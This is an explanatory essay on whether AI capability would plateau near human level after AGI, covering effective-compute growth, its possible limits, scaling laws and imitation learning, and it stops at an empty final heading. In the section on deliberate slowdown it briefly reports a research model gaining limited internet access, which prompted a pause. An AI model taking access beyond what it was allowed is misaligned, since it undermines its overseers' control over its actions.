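# Would AI stop near human level? Compute growth and the shape of progress after AGI

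## What "human level" and "effective compute" mean, and the argument against a plateau

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as a person. The computing power used for AI has grown steeply for more than a decade. If that growth continued after the first AGI, AI ability might level off near human level, keep rising through many advances, or rise until one particular capability changed almost everything.

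In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) map the ways AI could keep improving after that point and the obstacles to each. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies trying to build AGI. They published the study in June 2026 and revised it in November. Its definitions are a good place to start.

### AGI, ASI and the distance between them

They use "AGI" to mean a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) to mean one that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. AlphaGo is superhuman at the board game Go, and AlphaFold at predicting the shapes of proteins, but neither counts as ASI because each excels in only one field.

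They make the idea more concrete by comparing an ASI with tens of thousands of experts, about as many people as work in a whole research field or a large corporation. The experts work together for ten years on a single problem, with only the technology and accumulated knowledge of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat that group and would need perhaps a tenth of the time.

The definition limits the group to ten years and 2010 technology because better tools make people more capable, so "better than humans" would otherwise be a moving target. Without these limits, the group could in principle build its own ASI and give it the problem, and no machine could ever outperform the group. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system an ASI once help from a large group of people makes virtually no difference to what it can do. They dropped this definition partly because it sets the bar even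 higher and partly because it suggests that people would become obsolete, when people would still have to use the system to get results they find worthwhile.

A system that matched human experts in every field but surpassed them in none would be well above AGI and well short of ASI. So evidence that AI will pass the median person falls far short of showing that it will outdo an entire research field.

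Both definitions are based on a theoretical score that two members of the group, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, proposed in 2007. It averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose, giving simpler tasks more weight. Nobody can compute it, but it provides a way to treat intelligence as a continuum on which AGI and ASI are two regions, so neither needs a sharp border.

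### Why human level is a range

People differ in intelligence, so "human level" covers a range. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), an early philosophical analysis of the subject, distinguishes a machine at least as intelligent as the average person from "AI+", a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent person. A system could take years to get from the first level to the second.

A machine's abilities are also uneven, so there will probably never be a system whose abilities are all at human level at once. Suppose a system's skills improve at different speeds, and it counts as AGI only when most of them reach the level of the median person. The slower skills then determine the date, and the faster ones may have passed human level years earlier. Genewein and colleagues note that existing models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI, and conclude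 that the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks.

AI systems in December 2026 fit this description. In October, Anthropic's model Claude found an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time, contradicting a widely used conjecture. 3-SAT is a standard hard problem about whether a logical formula can be true. Genewein and colleagues cite that result but still list learning on the job, very long contexts and robust planning as clear weaknesses of current models.

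Part of the unevenness comes from AI being software. A language model can read several books in seconds and hold far more in working memory than a person can. Its operators can move it to a faster computer or copy it with everything it has learned, and the copies can pool their experience directly. All of these advantages grow with more computing power, which a brain can't use in a comparable way.

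### Effective compute and what it buys

Compute means computing power. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when algorithms need less computation to reach a fixed level of performance. If a laboratory triples its chips and, in the same year, finds a way to get the same results with half the computation, its effective compute grows sixfold. The measure combines better chips, more spending on chips and better algorithms into one number, which Genewein and colleagues estimate is growing about tenfold a year.

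A developer can divide compute between training, which produces a model, and running the finished model. Each running copy is called an instance, and a widely used model has many instances working in parallel. With more compute, a developer can run more instances, run them faster, or let each one work longer on a problem, for example by writing out a long chain of reasoning or by trying several solutions and keeping the best. The compute used for this longer work is called test-time compute. These uses compete because chip time used for longer reasoning is not available for another copy.

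### The argument before large models

The claim that machines would not stop at human level dates back to at least the early 1960s. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) thought that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine with the intelligence of a baby to cost many times as much, but thought that only "a further small percentage increase in cost" would then be needed to reach "the baby Newton and better". He suggested that people could teach such a machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

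Good did allow for a ceiling. Machines might turn out to be immensely useful for looking things up and uninspired at everything else. He regarded it as "odds on" that no such ceiling exists, and in a note he asked why people themselves are not cleverer. One possible answer is that a brain with too many neurons becomes impossible to organise, like an oversized firm, and that answer would be bad news for large machines too. Good preferred more ordinary explanations: perhaps neurons are already as small as they can be without too much noise, and heads as large as a body can carry. Limits of that kind do not apply to computers. (Good's guess for when all this would happen was 1978, so the age of the argument is no recommendation for anyone's timetable.)

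The best-known version came three years later. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This argument depends entirely on recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

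Chalmers showed that the first step past human level needs less than this, because human engineers might manage it alone. His argument depends on an "extendible method", a method of building AI that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. If human-level AI comes from an extendible method, people will soon be able to extend the method and build AI above human level. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because nobody knows how to improve it to get geniuses instead of human-level intelligence. Emulating a brain in a computer is not extendible either, since a more exact emulation is only a more exact copy. Machine learning appears to be extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Chalmers had to cover all of these routes in 2010. His premise is easier to accept now because today's leading systems come from machine learning.

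The argument depends mostly on the method being "extendible", though. A method can improve for decades and then stop improving, possibly near human level. Chalmers lists three ways this could happen: people may already be as intelligent as any system can be, they may sit on a local peak with no easy path upward, or they may be able to build minds only up to their own level. He thought these ideas had little plausibility to begin with, but he did not disprove them. A more specific worry now is that models trained on human writing inherit human concepts and cannot form new ones.

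Bostrom (2014) expressed the same expectation in *Superintelligence*, writing that the train of progress "might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station". This draws on the idea that the human range of ability is narrow. The difference between a village idiot and Einstein looks vast to people, but the web essay *Plenty of Room Above Us* argues that it is small compared with the difference between a mouse and the village idiot. The essay calls human ability a "narrow, accidental, temporary marker", fixed by such things as the slow firing of neurons and the size of skull that fits through a birth canal. This is much the same point as Good's about heads. If this is right, a system that improves at a steady pace should cross the human range quickly. But the comparison is only an illustration, since nobody has a scale that runs from a mouse to Einstein. We can check how long AI has taken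 to cross the human range in particular fields.

### The argument in its present form

The version in Genewein and colleagues adds a route that does not depend on any single system getting more intelligent. Set out as premises, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Effective compute keeps growing after the first AGI.
2. More effective compute makes single systems better.
3. Even if it did not, it would allow people to run more instances, and faster ones.
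4. Many instances working together can do more than one instance can.
5. So the capability of AI is unlikely to stay at human level.

Either better single systems or large teams of human-level systems would be enough for the conclusion to hold. So as long as compute keeps growing, progress would stop for long only if both failed. If compute stops growing, both are less likely to work, so the argument depends most on premise 1.

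Premise 3 is close to arithmetic. In an example from Genewein and colleagues, the first AGI is so expensive that its owner can run only 1,000 instances, and models then stop improving. With tenfold growth a year, the owner could run 10,000 instances after one year and 100 million after five, or a million instances running a hundred times faster. The example slightly overstates the growth because it puts all the new compute into running copies and treats every gain in algorithmic efficiency as a saving on running costs, although some of those gains only make training cheaper. Slower growth would delay the result by some years, but the owner could still eventually run far more instances or run them much faster.

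Premise 4 is much more disputed. A hundred million competent workers can do a great deal of work, but they may not be able to solve a problem that is beyond each of them. Genewein and colleagues think it likely that large enough groups would be superhuman "at least in a quantitative sense", but leave open how much ability a group gains as it grows, and on which tasks. Chalmers also treats speed and intelligence as separate, so a human-level mind running a hundred times faster is still a human-level mind, whereas the yardstick for ASI includes speed. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a large population of fast AGIs and still disagree about whether AI had stayed at human level.

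The argument does not assume recursive improvement, which is the main difference from Good's version. If AI also does AI research, effective compute should grow faster and single systems should improve sooner. The predicted outcome would then come earlier, but the argument does not depend on AI doing AI research.

Genewein and colleagues conclude, with low confidence, that AI is more likely to plateau before AGI, or to pass fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of ASI, than to stall exactly at human level. A stall there would require several of the obstacles they discuss to stop progress rather than only delay it. Their conclusion assumes that recursive improvement does not dramatically accelerate progress. They say they cannot rule out such an acceleration, which could make the transition to ASI quite rapid.

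The verdict depends heavily on the word "exactly". Human level is a range, and the distance from the median person to tens of thousands of coordinated experts is enormous. A stall at a single point would be a coincidence on almost any view of AI, but a stall somewhere in that range would be much less of one, so the verdict gives less reason to expect AI to get all the way across. Genewein and colleagues also concede that the idea of a stall at human level has some support, because that level is not arbitrary for systems that learn mainly from what people have written. They offer no probabilities, so the verdict is best read as informed judgement.

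### Plateau, continuous progress, decisive threshold

Progress after AGI could take several shapes. A plateau is a period of years in which capability hardly rises although effective compute keeps growing. If capability stalls because compute has run out, that is a shortage of inputs, which more investment might end. Continuous progress is improvement without large jumps above the earlier trend. Its opposite is a discontinuity, a single step equal to many years of progress on the earlier trend.

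A decisive threshold is a single capability level whose crossing accounts for most of the later change. The ability to do AI research without human help is an obvious candidate. Such a threshold does not require a discontinuity. AI could improve smoothly until it no longer needed human researchers, and most of the consequences could still come from crossing that level. Genewein and colleagues suggest instead that society would go through a series of large changes, rather than a single transformative step, as AI produces breakthroughs in one area of science and technology after another.

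Growth can be continuous and still be fast. Tenfold growth every year has no jumps, but it multiplies the starting amount by 100,000 in five years. Chalmers quotes a more extreme scenario that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Human-level AIs design computer chips and take two years to double the speed of computing. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the next three months. Each step only doubles the speed, but the times add up to four years, by which point there would have been infinitely many doublings.

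Growth of this type is hyperbolic, meaning that the percentage growth rate rises with the quantity itself. In exponential growth, a quantity x increases by kx per year, where k is a constant, so the percentage rate stays the same. If x instead increases by kx² per year, it reaches infinity after 1/(kx₀) years, where x₀ is its starting value. No physical process gets there. Genewein and colleagues note that frictions normally bend such a curve into an S-shape long before then, though nobody knows at what point this would happen for AI research. Progress can also be continuous but slow. If each equal step in ability requires ten times as much effective compute as the last, then tenfold annual growth in compute produces one step a year.

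## How fast effective compute grows and what could stop it

The figure of tenfold growth a year is the product of three rates. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.5 times a year, spending on AI hardware about 2.5 times, and algorithmic efficiency about 3 times. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. They warn that errors in the three rates compound, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

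### Chips and spending

The rate for chips is the best established of the three, because hardware has improved at about that pace for six decades. *Trends in AI*, which the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026, reports almost the same rate in recent data: the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. It was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so a flat year would be weak evidence that the trend had ended.

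The growth rate of spending depends on whose spending one counts. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. This figure already includes improvement in chips, while Genewein and colleagues use the same number for spending alone. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power each year, spending has to grow only by a factor of about 1.7 to match Epoch's figure. Worldwide, spending and better chips together would then multiply computing power by 2.5 a year, compared with 3.75 (1.5 × 2.5) in Genewein and colleagues' estimate. With their threefold yearly rate for algorithms, effective compute would grow by a factor of 7.5 a year.

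Older data show about the same growth rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. Performance grew about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, while the cost of the hardware only doubled each year.

The leading developers have increased their compute faster than the world as a whole has. Since 2020, the compute used to train the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth of compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's total if it buys a larger share of that total. Developers still have room to do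 this, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably goes elsewhere. But once a few developers hold most of the chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the total does.

Growth in that total has already slowed once. The computing power of quarterly chip sales grew about sixfold in 2023, then growth settled at 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

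### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure than chip sales. One method is to choose a level of performance, find the models that reached it with the least training compute at different dates, and see how quickly that amount fell. If reaching the same level takes a third as much compute as it did a year earlier, efficiency has tripled. Another method is to fit a statistical model of compute, date and performance to data from many AI systems.

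Anson Ho describes the weaknesses of both methods in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and few benchmarks stay useful for long, so there are few data points. Fitting a line to so few points occasionally gives absurd results, such as 30,000-fold progress a year. The statistical method may also wrongly assume that all developers have equally good software at any given date. Ho made this assumption in earlier work and concedes that, without it, growth might be as much as nine times slower.

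The published estimates also measure different things. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that better algorithms for recognising images were worth a doubling of compute every nine months, or 2.5 times a year. For language models from 2012 to 2023, Ho and colleagues estimated a doubling every eight months, or about 2.8 times a year. A later estimate, which Genewein and colleagues cite, combines many benchmarks and comes to about six times a year. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) arrives at 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

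Part of the gap comes from what the estimates include. The older ones for language models cover only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's figure includes the later stages, where much of the recent progress has taken place. It also measures catching up, meaning how little compute a new model needs to match a level another model has already reached. Catching up is often easier than moving ahead, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of an earlier model, BERT, for about 3% of the training compute. But BERT had to be trained first, so this gain does not show that the compute needed to build the most advanced models is falling at the same rate.

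Better data accounts for another part. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that developers have gained more from choosing and writing better training material than from inventing algorithms. Ho finds this plausible but is not convinced that the numbers support it, since some studies found very fast progress even after trying to exclude models that learned from other models.

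Ho's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency, across all stages of training, improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the factor is between 2 and 50. If hardware grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, effective compute would grow by a factor of 25, with a range of 5 to 125. Tenfold annual growth in effective compute is a cautious estimate within that range, and it could be off by more than a factor of two.

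### Gains that appear only at large scale

Multiplying the rates also assumes that they are independent, and they may not be. The estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the source of this gain. They took a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, reversed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and together they cut it by less than a factor of ten. Adding published estimates for changes that the team could not test still left the total below 100.

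They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, and it reaches a factor of 352 at 2023 training budgets if the trend continues that far. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data adds a factor of 3.7 at that scale. With the smaller improvements included, the total gain is a factor of 3,360, or about 2.1 times a year. The transformer and the better rule, whose gains both depend on scale, account for 88% of that total, measured in logarithms.

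If this is right, much of what looks like steady invention came from running a few good ideas on ever more hardware. The measured rate of progress also depends on the model used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, a newer design. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it doesn't grow at all relative to an ordinary transformer, because their advantage over it is twofold every year.

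*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the issue into two formulas. The usual assumption is

C = A · T

where C is an index of capability, T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Doubling A doubles C, whatever the amount of compute. The extreme alternative is

C = min(A, T) · T

Here better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. Suppose A is 100 and T is 10, so that C is 100. Raising A to 1,000 does not change C, but raising T to 20 increases C to 400. If hardware stopped growing, algorithmic progress would soon stop too.

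The real world is probably somewhere between the two. The largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had about 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, which is tiny by current standards. Ho objects that they extrapolate their results across about five orders of magnitude of compute and did not test better data or the later stages of training. Ho also notes that AI kept improving over the preceding year although training compute hardly grew, which is easier to explain by better data than by a few ideas that need scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds another possible explanation, that researchers may have developed algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If they stopped expecting it, they could look for algorithms that get more out of the hardware they have. So a halt in hardware growth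 would probably slow algorithmic progress without ending it, but the evidence is too thin to say by how much.

### If spending stopped growing

Better chips and better algorithms would make existing AI cheaper even if nobody spent more on hardware each year. Genewein and colleagues multiply the 1.5 for chips by about 3 for efficiency in running models, and use a cautious fourfold fall in cost a year. A workload that needs $1 billion of compute today would then cost about $244,000 after six years ($1 billion divided by 4⁶) and about $950 after ten. The result depends heavily on the yearly rate:

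| Yearly fall in cost | After six years | After ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 times: the cautious figure | $244,000 | $950 |
| 3.15 times: chips 1.5, algorithms 2.1 | $1.0 million | $10,400 |
| 1.5 times: chips only | $88 million | $17 million |

The middle row uses the 2.1 that Gundlach and colleagues found for training, and the bottom row shows the outcome if algorithmic progress stopped. Even then, the cost falls by a factor of almost 60 in a decade. But these figures are for a workload that AI can already do. A more capable system may need far more compute for each task, and the savings would then go toward better work instead of lower bills.

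Prices have fallen faster than this. In *The plunging price of thought*, Emberson and Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that price has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year. In one of their examples, which the economist Alex Tabarrok highlights in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), OpenAI's o3 model cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to score 75% on a test of doctoral-level science. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model got roughly the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

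A price includes the seller's profit, however, so competition can lower it without reducing the compute behind each answer. Price cuts of that kind can't continue for ten years, because they stop once the profit is gone. Gundlach, Lynch, Mertens and Thompson (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To isolate algorithmic progress, they looked only at open models, which any company can host, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left about threefold progress a year. The fourfold fall in cost is therefore a safer basis for a ten-year projection than the thirteenfold fall in price.

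### Chips, electricity and memory

If chip production hit a ceiling, the total stock of computing power would keep growing for years, but more slowly. Suppose the amount sold each year has been multiplying by 2.5 annually and then levels off because factories reach a limit. The installed total would still grow by 60% in the first year, 38% in the second and 27% in the third. It would stop growing only when old chips wore out as fast as new ones arrived, and even then better algorithms could raise effective compute.

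Chips were scarce in 2026, but production had not reached such a ceiling. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand, so paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. Yet Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter as in the second.

Electricity is a similar case. In January, the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice the consumption of New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated the demand at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state. The largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Developers can build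 a one-gigawatt site in about two years, so most of the capacity that will open in 2028 is already planned or under construction. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028.

The record for electrical power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, but Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power has doubled every seven, so computing power per watt at the largest sites grows about 40% a year. If data center owners could get no more electricity, they could still grow at something like that pace by replacing old chips with more efficient ones, for as long as chips kept improving. They can also look for power across more sites. The data centers that Anthropic is leasing through Fluidstack are on five sites with different developers, because land that already has permits and a large grid connection is scarce.

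Memory could also hold back compute, because a chip has to fetch data before it can calculate, and thousands of chips training one model have to exchange results. Genewein and colleagues warn that, as models grow, chips may spend more time moving data than calculating, so that each additional chip adds less. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put memory at 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. So far, memory has not become a tighter limit on running AI agents. Over the past year the capacity to run them grew 4.6 times, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. Training a single very large model is more vulnerable because it needs fast connections across a whole site, but even there the likely result is a lower return on each chip, not a halt. A shortage of training data would likewise reduce what a developer can do with its compute without reducing the compute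 itself.

### Money

Growth in spending is the trend least likely to last ten years. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. If it grew 2.5 times a year, it would pass $15 trillion, about half the size of the US economy, in three years. At 1.7 times a year, the slower rate implied by chip sales, that would take a little over five years. Neither rate can last a decade unless AI makes the economy grow faster than it ever has.

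The financial strain is already visible. Investment in computing infrastructure doubled as a share of US output, reaching 1.4% in early 2026. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at five of the largest cloud companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then need savings, borrowing or new shares to keep expanding.

Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Investors lent $34.5 billion of this to a separate company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion if Anthropic stops paying, and the main group of lenders with that protection accepted 5.75% interest. The lenders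 of the remaining $4.5 billion, who have no such protection and are repaid last, asked for 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The Information instead calls capital the primary bottleneck, citing a McKinsey projection that implies almost $7 trillion of investment by 2030.

The two views may be about different periods. Epoch AI has good evidence that money was available in 2026, but most of it was available because suppliers guaranteed the debts of their own customer. If AI revenue disappointed, Broadcom and Google would take losses just when the industry needed new money. Anthropic's filing for its share sale gives an idea of the amounts at risk. Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, that the company had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.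 That is about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's level of $17 billion. However, revenue had grown by 47% in a single quarter, and a few more years of growth near that rate would make the commitments affordable.

If the bet failed, spending could fall sharply, but the existing chips would remain, and creditors would have good reason to rent them out cheaply. Effective compute would then grow through better algorithms and gradual hardware replacement, perhaps by a factor of two to four a year instead of ten.

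### Deliberate slowdown

People could also decide to stop. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. In August it had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Pauses this short barely affect the trend, since compute growing tenfold a year grows only about 7% in eleven days. But they show that a leading developer can halt its main work at short notice when it sees a reason to.

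A law could keep a halt in place for longer. In December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, described the draft SAFE AI Act. The draft would let the US government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and Congress has not passed it. A strict limit would create a deliberate plateau in capability while it lasted, but it need not restrain compute, so companies could keep buying chips and improving algorithms. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, they would have a hundred times as much after two years, and capability could rise very quickly if the government then lifted the limit.

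Genewein and colleagues doubt that one country would maintain such a limit for long under economic and military competition, and note that development could move to places with looser rules. They also think that a large, visible accident could change what voters and governments will accept. To stop the growth of effective compute, governments would have to restrict chips in every country that can build large data centers, and also deal with researchers who find better algorithms for existing chips.

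## How compute raises a single system's ability, and what could hold it near human level

Growth in effective compute takes AI past human level only if developers can use it to build better systems. The most precise evidence that they can comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs and use to predict how well a larger model will do.

### Scaling laws

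A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text. Its error is high when it gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. In a common form of the scaling law, the error depends on training compute like this:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

L is the average error, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. E is the error that remains however much compute a developer uses, because even a perfect predictor can't know which word a writer will choose. The other term is the reducible error.

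Take α = 0.05 as an illustration. Ten times as much compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so it falls by about 11%. The next tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left. Small differences in α matter a great deal over many years, as a comparison with α = 0.1 shows:

| Growth in compute | Years at tenfold growth | Reducible error left (α = 0.05) | Reducible error left (α = 0.1) |
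| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 1 | 89% | 79% |
| 1,000 times | 3 | 71% | 50% |
| 1 million times | 6 | 50% | 25% |
| 10 billion times | 10 | 32% | 10% |

With the lower α, a developer needs a million times as much compute to halve the reducible error. If compute grows tenfold each year, that takes six years, and the reducible error falls by the same percentage every year. These steady gains depend on compute growing exponentially. If the developer instead added an amount equal to its starting compute each year, the first addition would cut the reducible error by 3.4%, and the tenth would cut it by only 0.5%.

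*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 study that found smooth trends of this kind across six orders of magnitude. Genewein and colleagues write that such formulas have predicted the performance of much larger models from the same family remarkably well, but have failed in some other settings. A curve can flatten early because of a model's design. For example, a model that can read only a limited stretch of text at a time can't use a clue outside that stretch. More compute won't change this, so researchers have to find a better design.

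We also can't tell from a lower error which abilities a model will have. The error is an average over an enormous number of words, most of which have nothing to do with hard thinking. An 11% fall could come from better guesses about names and dates, or from better arithmetic. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that a model's average score across many benchmarks is fairly predictable from its compute, but that score is also an average, so it doesn't show whether a given skill arrives gradually or suddenly. No one knows how to convert error into general ability, either. Genewein and colleagues think that exponential growth in compute could produce anything from linear to exponential growth in capability.

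The formula has no term for human performance, and its curve does not change shape where a model predicts text as well as a person does. E depends on how unpredictable the text is and on the model's design, and neither has much to do with the abilities of human readers.

Machine intelligence has a theoretical maximum far above human level. AIXI, a theoretical agent, has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. It can't be computed, but some algorithms approximate it and are guaranteed to keep improving as they get more compute. However, the simplest of them need enormous amounts of compute for small gains. Chess has the same problem on a smaller scale. Exhaustive search needs an impractical amount of compute long before it reaches the level of the best engines, which get there by skipping unpromising moves. More compute therefore has to be combined with better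 methods of search and learning, and researchers could run out of better methods even if compute keeps growing.

### The "no human ceiling" assumption

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind base their approach to AGI safety on five assumptions. One, which they call "no human ceiling", is that AI will keep improving at a task after it matches the most capable person. They give three reasons. AI already outperforms everyone at some tasks, such as chess and predicting protein shapes. AI systems are becoming more general, so they should come to outperform everyone at more tasks. And Shah and colleagues found no principled argument that progress would stop at the level of the best humans.

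This is a sensible basis for safety planning, which only requires superhuman AI to be a serious possibility, but it is weaker as a forecast. The protein system learned from laboratory measurements and the best game programs learned from the results of games, whereas general systems have learned mostly from human writing. If there is a ceiling, human writing is the most likely cause, so success in chess is little evidence about whether general systems will reach one. Shah and colleagues call their evidence for the last point "somewhat anecdotal". Three of them (Samuel Albanie, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg) later joined Genewein and colleagues in describing the "abstraction barrier", a possible argument of the kind Shah and colleagues had failed to find.

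Many researchers doubted in 2025 that scaling would get AI even to human level. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 researchers, and 76% thought that scaling up large language models was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The article was written before GPT-5 was released and cites the model's absence as a sign of trouble, so that evidence is out of date.

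The survey question also concerned a method that developers no longer use on its own. Genewein and colleagues agree that pretraining ever larger models would not be enough for AGI, but they report that over the past year the later stages of training have begun to use at least as much compute as pretraining. AI systems have since solved a famous open problem by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. The survey is a useful record of what experts expected in 2025, but it is poor evidence about the systems of late 2026.

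### Learning from human writing

The simplest argument that AI would stop near human level is that a model trained to predict human writing learns to write like a human. If it imitated people perfectly, it would be only as good as they are.

Predicting text can be harder than writing it, though. A scientific paper describes an experiment and then gives the result. The researchers learned the result by running the experiment, but a model that predicts the next sentence has to work it out from the description. To do this well every time, it would need to understand the subject better than the researchers did. Training rewards that understanding but does not guarantee that a model will acquire it, and a model that has it may still write like an average author when asked for a paper.

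A setting called temperature partly controls how often a model that imitates people repeats their mistakes. At temperature 1, the model picks each option as often as it predicts people would. Near temperature 0, it always picks the likeliest option. Suppose that each of many chess players finds the best move in some position 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of a dozen mistakes, each 5% of the time. A perfect imitator at temperature 1 also finds the best move 40% of the time. Near temperature 0, it finds that move every time, because the best move is more common than any single mistake.

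In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this works in real chess. They trained small transformers on games from the website Lichess, using only players rated up to a set limit. The models saw only lists of moves, never a board or the rules. Each then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish. At a temperature close to 0, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. Much of the gain came from large improvements in a few positions, probably those where a weak player blunders.

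Zhang and colleagues prove that a model sampled at temperature 1 cannot have a higher expected score than its best teacher if all teachers contribute equally. Its expected score is then the average of its teachers' scores, which cannot exceed the highest of them.

The vote also works only if the players make different mistakes. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in these players' moves. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. If the players in the example who miss the best move all choose the same bad move, that move wins the vote 60 to 40, and the model plays worse than any of the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond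 any human expert.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways, besides voting, that a model can learn more from a group than any member knows. It can follow different people on different subjects, since lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do. It can also combine what they know. If one expert knows who employs a person and another knows where that employer has its office, a model that has read both may be able to infer where the person works.

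To test this, Abreu and colleagues invented a world of fictional facts, gave simulated experts incomplete and partly false knowledge of it, and trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, on what the experts wrote. When each expert knew only 20% of the facts but their errors were independent, a model trained on the writing of 100 experts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. Models could also do well when each expert knew 10% or less, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

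These results are good evidence against a ceiling at the level of any individual. They are weaker evidence about ASI, because human groups can also vote, ask the right specialist and combine what they know, and an ASI has to beat large groups that do this well.

Written records have another weakness when a model has to act instead of answering questions. Suppose doctors prescribe an antibiotic only after a positive test, but their records leave out the test. A model that imitates the records will sometimes prescribe the antibiotic without a test. It may then treat its own prescription as a sign that the patient has an infection, because the two always went together in the records. Genewein and colleagues list such "self-delusions" among the problems that might require a major change of method. A model can avoid them by acting for itself and seeing what happens.

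### Learning from results

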